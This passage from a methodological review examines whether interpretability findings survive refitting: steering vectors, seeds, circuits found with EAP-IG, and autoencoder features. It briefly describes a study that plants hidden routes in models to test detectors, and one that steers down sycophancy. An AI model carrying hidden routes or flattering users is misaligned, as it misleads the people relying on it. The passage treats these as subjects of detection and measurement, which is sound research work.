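Much of the evidence on refitting comes from steering vectors, the directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Early papers mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined individual inputs across 40 datasets and two models. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. They fitted one vector per dataset and prompt setting, so their results show variation between evaluation inputs, not between refits. This matters for leave-one-out tests because they usually score averages, so every fit could pass while shifting behaviour the wrong way on a large minority of inputs.

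Tan and colleagues also compared vectors by their effects. They fitted a vector in one prompt setting, tested it in another, and divided its effect by that of a vector fitted in the second setting. Many vectors carried over reasonably well, but for several concepts a modest change in the prompt made them fail. This ratio is a more direct measure than cosine similarity of how well a vector works in a new setting.

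In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) varied the number of fitting pairs and the type of prompt. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun compared a reference vector computed from 500 pairs with vectors computed from random subsets. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for most datasets with 100 pairs, and above 0.95 with 150.

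These subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the cosine. If the noise is independent across pairs, a cosine of exactly 0.9 between a 100-pair subset and the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100 pairs, and about 0.09 between two separate sets of three pairs from the same data. This shows how unstable a three-pair direction can be, though prompts that differ in a single word, like those of Wei and colleagues, are probably much less noisy.

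Braun then fitted vectors with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the final answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Averaged over the datasets, all seven types shifted the model in the intended direction, and none was clearly better than the rest. If one type of vector worked well on a dataset, the others generally did too. The types agreed much less on individual inputs, where some were even negatively correlated. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect while acting on different inputs.

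The thesis gives mixed evidence on whether a stable direction steers better. Across the 36 datasets, those whose vectors stabilized with fewer pairs were easier to steer, but this pattern doesn't hold across prompt types. When the prompt included an instruction but no final answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, yet the resulting vectors steered no better than the others. One likely explanation is that many pairs share the instruction text, so the average quickly settles on whatever that text contributes.

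Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, study models that can answer with or without written reasoning. Their direction is the average activation with reasoning minus the average without. When they re-estimated it on 120 new mathematics problems, its cosine with the original direction was 0.945. Using one sampled answer per original problem instead of 16 gave a cosine of 0.998, but that comparison keeps the same problems, so it mainly shows that the extra samples were unnecessary.

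A cosine similarity of 0.945 is impressive for data with no overlap. It corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, so the two directions could still have different effects if the original is nearly perpendicular to what drives the output. This is unlikely here, because adding the original direction recovered 92 to 110 per cent of the accuracy gained by the best further training. Still, the robustness check compares only the directions, not their effects. Liu and Honavar estimated the original direction on the same 120 problems they used to measure accuracy, so steering with the second direction would have tested the effect on problems not used to estimate it.

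### Can the effect pick out one direction?

In the three-pair example, adding any multiple of (0.6, 1) to a direction leaves its effect unchanged, because the dot product of (0.6, 1) with (1, −0.6) is zero. The directions (1, 1) and (−2, −4) both have an effect of 0.4, although they point in nearly opposite directions. A researcher who knows only the effect can't tell which of them produced it.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. Adding a steering vector v to the activations at a small scale α changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each score to each activation. If a nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then adding any multiple of u to v gives another vector with approximately the same effect. There are infinitely many such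 vectors, so behaviour alone can't identify v.

The proof has a gap because J depends on the prompt, so a vector u that changes nothing on one prompt may have an effect on another. For v and v + u to be equivalent everywhere, Ju would have to be zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't prove that such a u exists. They also acknowledge they haven't shown that the inactive directions they estimate from activations are the ones their theorem requires.

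Their experiments cover five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. They add a random perpendicular vector of length one to the steering vector and compare the outputs using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread. The average d is 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other, below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a difference as negligible. But random directions in a large space often have little effect, and if the steering vector is much longer than one, adding a vector of length one barely changes it.

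A second experiment compares the average difference with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two range from −0.54 to 0.32, while Cohen's d stays below 0.27. This result is more interesting, but a principal component's sign is arbitrary, and under the linear approximation, flipping it would reverse the component's effect. Two vectors can also match because neither has much effect, so the comparison should include the unsteered output. The results for truthfulness and agreeableness go against the claim of equivalence, with d reaching about 0.7 on prompts like those used for fitting. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but extra noise increases the spread and would normally make d smaller.

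Refits that point in different directions but have similar effects are compatible with the claim that adding such a vector makes a model more formal. They are evidence against the stronger claim that one particular vector is the model's representation of formality. A high cosine between refits wouldn't establish that stronger claim, because with enough data every refit will approach the average difference over all pairs of a given kind, whether or not the model uses that direction in any special way.

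Researchers can sometimes tell in advance which parts of a fit the data cannot determine. Eldagla and colleagues model people's preferences with a set of basis directions and a weight for each direction. Mixing the directions and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged, so two refits could have quite different basis directions and still be the same model. Eldagla and colleagues therefore analyse only the weighted combinations of directions, which also stay the same.

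## What does changing the random seed test?

A new random seed changes only the steps of a procedure that draw random numbers, whereas leaving out examples changes the data used for the fit. Computing a difference in means doesn't use random numbers, so repeating it with ten seeds adds no evidence about the fit.

### What a seed can vary

Researchers use seeds for at least five purposes in this kind of work.

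| What the seed changes | What a stable result shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples go into fitting and which into evaluation | The result doesn't depend on one lucky split | Data from another source |
| The starting values of a learned intervention | Training reaches a similar effect from different starting points | Other fitting examples |
| The text a model samples | The effect isn't an accident of a few completions | The fit, if the researcher made it beforehand |
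| The random control | The effect beats the control whichever one the researcher draws | The fit, which stays the same |
| The training of the model itself | Other models trained by the same recipe show the effect | Other recipes, data and sizes |

A small spread on one measure is also weak evidence that the spread on another will be small. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They used three seeds, which changed how they split the questions. The standard deviation of the AUROC over these seeds was below 0.02 for ten of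 their eleven models, but it was about 0.20 for two of the models when they applied probes to a different dataset.

### Learned interventions and the hardware they run on

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a direction by training instead of averaging. It starts from a random direction and uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence about a king and the same sentence about a queen. At each step, it copies the part of the activations along the current direction from the queen run into the king run and checks whether the model now gives "she" a higher probability than "he". It then adjusts the direction slightly to strengthen this effect. A different starting direction can lead to a different final direction, so new seeds are informative here.

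In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) study whether such interventions can produce the right answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary inputs. They plant hidden routes in four models, so they know which successes depend on a planted route, and use AUROC to score how well detectors identify those successes. For the three larger models, they use three seeds, each of which changes the prompt split, the planted routes and the starting point of DAS.

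No qualitative conclusion changed between seeds. The main detector's average score varied by at most 0.11 between seeds for the kinds of route it should be able to detect. A simpler detector, which measures how far the altered activations lie from normal ones, varied more, and in one comparison its three averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.46. All three are below 0.5, so it ranked the successes the wrong way round under every seed. Each seed changed the prompts, the planted routes and DAS's starting point together, so these spreads can't show how much DAS depends on its starting point. Measuring that would require varying only the starting point.

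Liu and Chen also reran one GPT-2 experiment on a different GPU with the same code, settings and seed. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which is close to chance, and their main detector's fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The number of successes that depended on the planted route also changed, from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. Liu and Chen attribute the differences to DAS training and to a matrix decomposition that came out differently on the two machines. GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently, and 150 steps of training can amplify these small differences. A direction computed by averaging would also differ in its last decimals, but no training would amplify the difference.

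The shift of 0.21 isn't directly comparable to the variation between seeds, most of which is smaller, because it is the largest of several changes in a single experiment, while each seed figure averages up to eight experiments. If eight experiments shifted independently by about 0.21 each, their average would typically shift by only 0.07. Liu and Chen therefore report only averages over many experiments. For a single learned intervention, using the same seed on another machine may amount to using a new seed, so a paper should report the hardware as well as the seed.

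### How much a random control can vary

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looks for the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, these heads help the model predict B. Xu sets the output of the selected heads to zero and measures how often the model's top guess is still B. As a control, Xu does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Xu first draws each control once, then repeats the draw with eight more seeds in three models.

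| Model | Accuracy with nothing removed | Control, original seed | Control, mean of eight more seeds | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing random heads under the original seed made the model nine times as accurate. Xu tried several explanations and found no consistent cause. Most draws don't have this effect. Without the 28.30% draw, the other seven average about 5.1% accuracy, close to the intact model's.

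Removing the selected heads brings accuracy in Pythia 1B down to zero. The effect appears to be 36 percentage points when measured against the original control, but it is 8 against the mean of the eight new controls and 4 against the intact model. Only the baseline differs, so an unlucky control can inflate an effect severalfold. It can also hide one, especially if researchers subtract the strongest of eight controls, as Wei and colleagues do, because one unusual draw affects a maximum even more than a mean.

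Xu advises using at least five seeds when the control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers one seed adequate when the control stays close to the intact model. But the researcher applies this rule after seeing only one draw. Someone who had started with a typical draw in Pythia 1B would probably have noticed nothing odd and stopped there. It is safer to use five or more seeds from the start, and each extra draw takes only one more pass over 2,000 short sequences.

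### When one seed is enough

Cho and colleagues use a single seed for their causal experiments and rely on a large evaluation set instead. They fit a direction for correctness on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, then add it at strengths from −5 to 5 while the model answers the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate falls by 9.1 percentage points from one extreme to the other. A random direction raises it by 0.8 points, and a direction perpendicular to the fitted one raises it by 0.3 points.

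This is sound for the fit. They always fit on the first 200 questions, the fitting method has only one solution, and the model always writes its most probable next token. A new seed would therefore have changed only the control directions, both of which have effects far smaller than 9.1 points. Only refitting on other questions would show how much the result depends on the 200 used for fitting.

The same practice gives weaker evidence in Gemma-2-2B, one of five other models that Cho and colleagues steer. There the fitted direction lowers the error rate by 2.8 points, while the random direction raises it by 3.1 and the perpendicular one by 4.5. They subtract the perpendicular direction's effect from the fitted one's and report a specific effect of 7.3 points, but 4.5 of those points come from one random draw. The fitted direction's own effect is also small for a test of this size. The standard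 error of the difference between the runs at the two extremes would be about 2.8 points if they had used separate sets of 617 questions, and it is probably smaller because both runs use the same questions. The result still needs more control directions.

They also use the single seed for DAS, where the seed matters more because DAS is trained. They vary the number of dimensions DAS can use and conclude that at most five carry the signal for correctness. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best AUROC is 0.944, with two or three dimensions, but AUROC is still 0.943 with sixteen. Another seed could easily reverse a gap of 0.001, so the limit of five is not well supported for this model.

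One seed is enough if the fit and the model's answers involve no randomness and the effect is much larger than the effects of several different controls. It also helps if the claim is about one particular model, since none of these seeds changes the model's weights.

### Retraining the model

A language model usually starts training with random weights and sees the data in a random order. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most papers on BERT, an early language model from Google, had studied the same released copy, so their findings might have been peculiar to that copy. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

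"The MultiBERTs" proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which separately resamples the models and the test questions so that its confidence interval covers uncertainty from both. For an intervention, the paper recommends a paired design, in which the researcher measures each model with and without the intervention and averages the differences. This way, a model that is better at the task overall doesn't distort the result.

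*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent collection, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, accuracy was much the same from run to run, but the individual answers agreed less well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 between runs. Two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers in accuracy, and both had spikes in their training loss. A researcher who picked one of those ten at random would have a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

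These comparisons cover only the models' answers, not their causes. To test a causal finding, researchers must refit the component in every model, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system and a direction from one run is meaningless in another. They can then compare the components' effects across models, but not the vectors themselves.

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on a task that requires recalling a codeword from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but the heads Xu identified were in the first layer of one model and in the last three layers of the others. Removing the four first-layer heads cut that one model's accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while removing from it the heads that a second model relied on left its accuracy at 84 per cent. The claim that first-layer heads do the recall therefore holds for that model but does not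 generalize to others trained the same way.

In the second model, however, removing the first-layer heads with the same four numbers lowered accuracy from 53 to 25 per cent, as much as removing the heads identified in that model. Xu infers that both models use these heads. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do the same job. Xu doesn't report a control that removes four other first-layer heads from the second model, which would show whether removing these four does more damage.

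Retraining is rarely practical for larger models. The largest PolyPythias model has about a seventh as many parameters as the smallest models Wei and colleagues study. They test one trained copy each of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so they can't tell whether Llama failed to meet the criterion because of how developers train Llama models or because of chance in one training run.

### Separating the variation of fits and seeds

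If a researcher tests every fit with every seed, the results show how much each contributes to the variation. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Write the effect of fit f under seed s as

E(f, s) = μ + a(f) + b(s) + c(f, s),

where μ is the overall average, a(f) is what the fit adds, b(s) is what the seed adds, and c(f, s) is the remainder. Here are invented effects for four fits to separate data, each tested with the same three sets of random controls.

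| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fit B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Fit C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Fit D | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

To get the remainder in a cell, subtract its row and column averages and add the overall average. For fit A and seed 1 this gives 0.95 − 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.05. With F fits and S seeds, the variance of the remainder is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (F − 1)(S − 1), which is 0.02/6, or 0.0033. The fit averages have a variance of 0.067, but a little of that comes from the remainder, so

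variance between fits = variance of the fit averages − (variance of the remainder)/S.

This gives a variance of 0.066, or a standard deviation of 0.26. The same calculation on the columns, dividing by F instead of S, gives a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds.

The overall average of 0.50 has a standard error of √(0.066/4 + 0.009/3 + 0.003/12), or 0.14. Treating the twelve cells as independent would give 0.07. Unlimited seeds would only reduce the correct standard error to 0.13, whereas four more fits would reduce it to 0.11.

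The calculation can separate the variation between seeds from the remainder only if each seed produces the same random draws in every fit. Leave-one-out fits also need a correction because they share data. With n pairs, multiplying the variance between the n leave-one-out fits by (n − 1)²/n gives the jackknife variance for the full fit. The factor is 4/3 for three pairs and about 98 for a hundred. The 24 cells of Wei and colleagues are crossed in this way, so the calculation could be done with their unpublished effects.

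### How little three seeds say about a spread

Three seeds also give a very poor estimate of the variation between seeds. The table shows the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one, assuming the results are normally distributed.

| Number of seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.4 |

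For one detector in Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen report seed averages between 0.73 and 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.10. That figure matches the formula that divides by the number of seeds, while the usual estimate divides by one less and gives 0.12. The interval for the true standard deviation then runs from 0.06 to about 0.75. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the data set no useful upper limit on the variation.

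Reporting the range instead of the standard deviation doesn't help much. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the result from a fourth seed has a one in two chance of falling outside the range of the first three. With 19 seeds, the chance that the next result falls outside their range drops to one in ten.

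## Does refitting select the same heads, circuits or features?

In the tests described so far, the researcher chooses the component's location and refits only its direction. Many procedures also select the component, for example by ranking all the attention heads in a model and keeping the best few. Unlike a direction, which can shift slightly between fits, a head is either kept or dropped, so a small change in the scores can change which heads are kept. The new set of heads may still have almost the same effect on the output.

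### Three lists of heads

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) look for the heads that respond to counts in Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads. Each prompt contains 200 letters, all Bs or Cs, followed by 50 As and a cue for one of two words. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts the model's preference between the words. The researchers narrow the heads to 48 candidates, then build a set of up to 12, each time adding the head that most improves a combined score for removing and reproducing the shift.

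In one setting, each seed puts the letters in a new random order. Li and colleagues list the selected heads for three seeds. In the table, 17.3 means head 3 in layer 17.

| Head | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 14.7, 15.10, 17.3, 19.14 | selected | selected | selected |
| 19.6 | selected | selected | – |
| 12.14 | – | selected | selected |
| 16.1, 16.14 | selected | – | – |

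The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Seeds 0 and 1 have six heads in common out of nine selected in total, so their index is 6/9, or 0.67. The index is 5/9 (0.56) for seeds 0 and 2, and 6/7 (0.86) for seeds 1 and 2.

An index of 0.5 means that two sets of equal size share two thirds of their members, rather than half, and an index of 0.8 means they share almost nine tenths. If the sizes differ, the index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, so lists of eight and six heads can't score above 0.75. Two random lists of seven heads out of 384 would usually share none, so all three overlaps are far above chance.

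The effect of removing the selected heads varied much less than the lists of heads did. Over five seeds, removing the selected heads eliminated 87 per cent of the shift on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers eliminated 7 per cent. The effect is probably stable because the first few heads the search adds account for most of it. In this setting, the first four heads eliminate about 75 per cent of the shift, the first six 84 per cent, and all twelve 89 per cent, so it hardly matters which heads are added last.

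Close rankings change easily. Suppose two heads have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and each is estimated from a sample of prompts with an independent standard error of 0.10. The weaker head ranks higher 36 per cent of the time. If only one of the two can be selected, two refits select different heads 46 per cent of the time, although swapping the heads changes the effect by only 0.05.

In three other settings, where the order of the letters is fixed, all five seeds gave identical lists. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence of stability, because every seed used the same prompts.

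### What a circuit is and how EAP-IG finds one

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. To define one, they represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the later one takes as input what the earlier one added to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 156 such nodes and 32,491 edges, counting each head's three inputs separately.

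To score an edge, researchers apply activation patching to that edge alone, copying its value from a run on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. Doing this for every edge of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates all the scores at once:

estimated effect of an edge = (value in the corrupted run − value in the normal run) · g,

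where g is the gradient, the sensitivity of the output to each number the edge carries. A gradient at one point describes only tiny changes, so edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages g over several points on the line between the normal and corrupted inputs. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the prompts and keeps the strongest edges.

### How much circuits vary

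In the 2026 version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues test how much circuits found this way depend on the data and settings. They study GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The three tasks are to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, to choose a verb that agrees with its noun, and to complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned.

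In GPT-2 small, where it was feasible to compute exact effects, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Even over 100 prompts, a standard deviation that large leaves a standard error of at least 10 per cent of the average, enough to reorder edges with similar scores.

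They then rerun the whole procedure on changed data, bootstrapping the prompts 100 times, drawing new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Name | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Name | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
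| Year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Year | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on verbs are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because that circuit has only one edge with the default settings. The other seven bootstrap values average 0.50.

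Méloux and colleagues found higher overlaps on new datasets and paraphrases, and infer that the general mechanism is more robust than the specific edges. That explanation is doubtful for the new datasets. Bootstrapping approximates drawing a fresh sample of the same size, so bootstrap samples and new datasets should give similar overlaps. The gap suggests that the runs also differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

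A circuit's error rate is how often the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. This rate was more stable than the list of edges. For the instruction-trained Llama on years, bootstrapped circuits overlapped by only 0.33, yet their error rate was 21 per cent with a standard deviation of about two points. An error rate can also be stable but high. On verbs, the bootstrapped Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the inputs, so their moderate overlap is of little use.

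Changing the settings on fixed data has a similar result. For the instruction-trained Llama on years, one variant of EAP-IG gives a circuit of 28 edges and another gives one of 10. The two circuits share three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size, and it couldn't have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The circuits have similar error rates, at 19 and 20 per cent.

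Similar error rates don't show that two circuits work the same way, because the circuits may fail on different inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies one task in GPT-2 small, varying the method, metric, prompt wording and other defensible choices. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 for the resulting circuits and concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated. It also finds that circuits of a fixed size are more stable than random ones, so the selection carries information.

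The circuits in the study by Méloux and colleagues also vary only within a small part of the model. When they changed several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. The most frequent edge appeared in 92 per cent of the circuits, the tenth most frequent in 62 per cent and the fiftieth in 49 per cent. A table of these frequencies is more informative than any one circuit because it distinguishes the edges that recur reliably from those that appear only in some circuits.

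Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average pairwise Jaccard index and the relative spread of the error rate across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, try others, and vary the corruption of the input. In GPT-2 small, for example, the overlap between circuits was most erratic when noise with a strength of about 0.2 was added to the input. They tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the one-edge circuit in the table reaches that minimum under the bootstrap.

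### Can better methods or more data remove the instability?

Some of the instability comes from the estimation method and the choice of data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a modified method, CEAP, and tests it on four samples of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. CEAP selected more consistent circuits than EAP-IG, and its circuits matched the full model about as well. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits. A dataset that mixes templates may therefore yield a different circuit whenever resampling changes the mixture.

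*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeats circuit discovery in an image model with new seeds. The circuits became steadily more consistent as the number of images grew. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, but more data wouldn't rule out the possibility that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

Another approach is to leave borderline cases undecided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset and includes a component only if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold. The resulting circuits were highly stable over 40 seeds on 100 image classes. The seeds vary the deletions, so this stability is little evidence of whether a newly collected set of images would yield the same circuits.

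### Stable selection without specificity

A procedure can also select the same components every time because they matter for almost everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examine six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they select the top 10 per cent of components by EAP-IG score. The task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. This measures consistency between prompts rather than between refits, but a circuit with low consistency is likely to change when the prompts do.

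When the components were heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits were very consistent across prompts, with the task circuit covering a median of 89 per cent of the components selected for a single prompt. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, so the same overlap between two refits for one task would be no evidence that the circuit is specific to that task.

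Single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Median coverage was only 4 per cent, but removing a task's own neurons damaged that task far more than removing another task's neurons. Coverage may be low partly because the models have hundreds of times as many neurons as heads and blocks, which leaves many more near-ties to resolve.

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. When Li and Subramani replaced EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a different attribution signal instead of the gradient, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Comparing only EAP-IG refits would miss this disagreement, even if their overlap was high.

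### Features from retrained autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_F f_F.

Here b is a fixed vector, each f is a direction in the dictionary, and each z is the strength of that direction in the current activation. Most strengths are zero. The network's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers train both to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few directions at a time. They call each direction with its strength a feature, and hope that it corresponds to one concept.

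A new training seed can produce a different dictionary from the same activations. Feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 640 in one run has no connection with feature 640 in the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore match the features of two runs to maximize average cosine similarity. They count a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

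In Pythia-160M, two autoencoder runs with 32,768 features each shared 42 per cent of them (a Jaccard index of 0.27). In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent (0.18). Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features had no match in any other run. Many unmatched features had clear interpretations, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily reappear. The overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with a penalty on total feature strength than with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

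Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that don't reappear matter. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Masking the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable ones.

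Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared in other runs, but together each run's unstable directions covered much the same region of activation space, so these features weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each run divides this region differently. A causal claim about the region can therefore survive retraining even though a claim about a single unstable feature is fragile.

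*CircuitSteer* (2026) shows how a later step can hide such differences. It finds a circuit of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and averages their directions into steering vectors. Two resamples of the examples gave circuits whose edges overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The steering vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and the reduction in each behaviour barely changed. Averaging makes the vector insensitive to which edges are in the circuit, so the vector's stability is evidence for the vector and its effect, but not for the circuit.

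### One role with an effect and another without

In one neutrino study, the feature numbers change but the causal results don't. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, study a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. They trained four autoencoders with 1,024 features each, and all four reconstructed the activations almost equally well, explaining 99.4 per cent of the variance.

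They matched features between runs by role, meaning how a feature responds to different events. In one role, a feature supports the representation of brightness. It is active on many events, and its average strength rises with total light. Another role is to respond to bright events with little noise, which they call clean. The table shows how much the error in the estimated direction changes when they remove the feature with each role.

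| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness-support feature | 973 | 119 | 661 | 781 |
| Change in error | +13.5° | +14.8° | +11.6° | +14.6° |
| Clean-event feature | 640 | 754 | 617 | 947 |
| Change in error | +0.03° | +0.03° | −0.04° | −0.01° |

The clean-event features distinguish clean events from noisy ones well, but removing them affects the model's original output no more than removing unrelated features does. However, when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output to predict the size of the error, it relied on the clean-event feature. The null result therefore applies to the original output and does not rule out other uses of the information.

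Even the role that had an effect should be named cautiously. Raising and lowering the brightness-support feature both made the estimates worse, so a higher value doesn't simply represent more light. In one run, two features performed the role together.

Grouping features can bring selection problems back. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also removed all features that become less active as noise increases. This had no effect in three runs but changed the output by about 10 degrees in the fourth, because the group in that run happened to include a support feature. Researchers who match features by role should define each role before measuring effects. Otherwise they can pick a feature with the desired effect in each run and define its role afterwards.

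### Which claim does each pattern support?

Assuming the intervention itself is a fair test, researchers can match the strength of a claim to what stays the same between refits.

| What stays the same between refits | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The same head, with a similar effect when researchers change it alone | This head does it |
| The effect of the selected set, well above that of random sets of equal size, while some members change | Some small set does it |
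| The effect of changing the layer's whole state or a whole region of it, while individual components change | The information is used somewhere in this layer |

A head that is selected every time may still have little effect on its own. When all the Bs come before the Cs, Li and colleagues need only head 10.2, and removing it eliminates 91 per cent of the shift. The same head is on all three random-order lists, but on random-order prompts it is one contributor among several. Replacing its output alone with its average from prompts with the other count scores only 0.07 there, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the shift.

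The random-order results support the second claim. Researchers could check whether the five shared heads are sufficient by removing those five alone, then removing only the heads that differ between lists. They should also test each list on prompts used to select heads with another seed.

Two lists with no heads in common could still both be right. If one head passes information to another, removing either one interrupts the flow of information, and a search may find only one of them. If two heads can substitute for each other, removing just one may have little effect, and researchers have to remove both to see the effect.

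The third claim is much weaker, but it is often the only one the evidence supports. For instance, Wei and colleagues' whole-vector swap in Qwen shows that the state at the last token carries the information the answer depends on, but it doesn't identify which heads put that information there or which directions hold it.

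## What should count as a pass?

A refitting test produces one effect for each combination of fit, seed and partition, so researchers need a rule for deciding whether a finding passes. Wei and colleagues require a positive effect in all six combinations of seed and partition for at least three of the four fits, but they don't explain why. Routing at the earlier layers would have passed in all three of their models if they had required only two fits, and only in Gemma if they had required all four.

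### Five kinds of rule

Most pass criteria use one or more of these rules.

| Rule | What helps a component pass | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The effect has the same sign in every cell | Consistency | The size of the effect |
| A minimum share of fits pass | Agreement among most fits | Which fits fail, and how much data the fits share |
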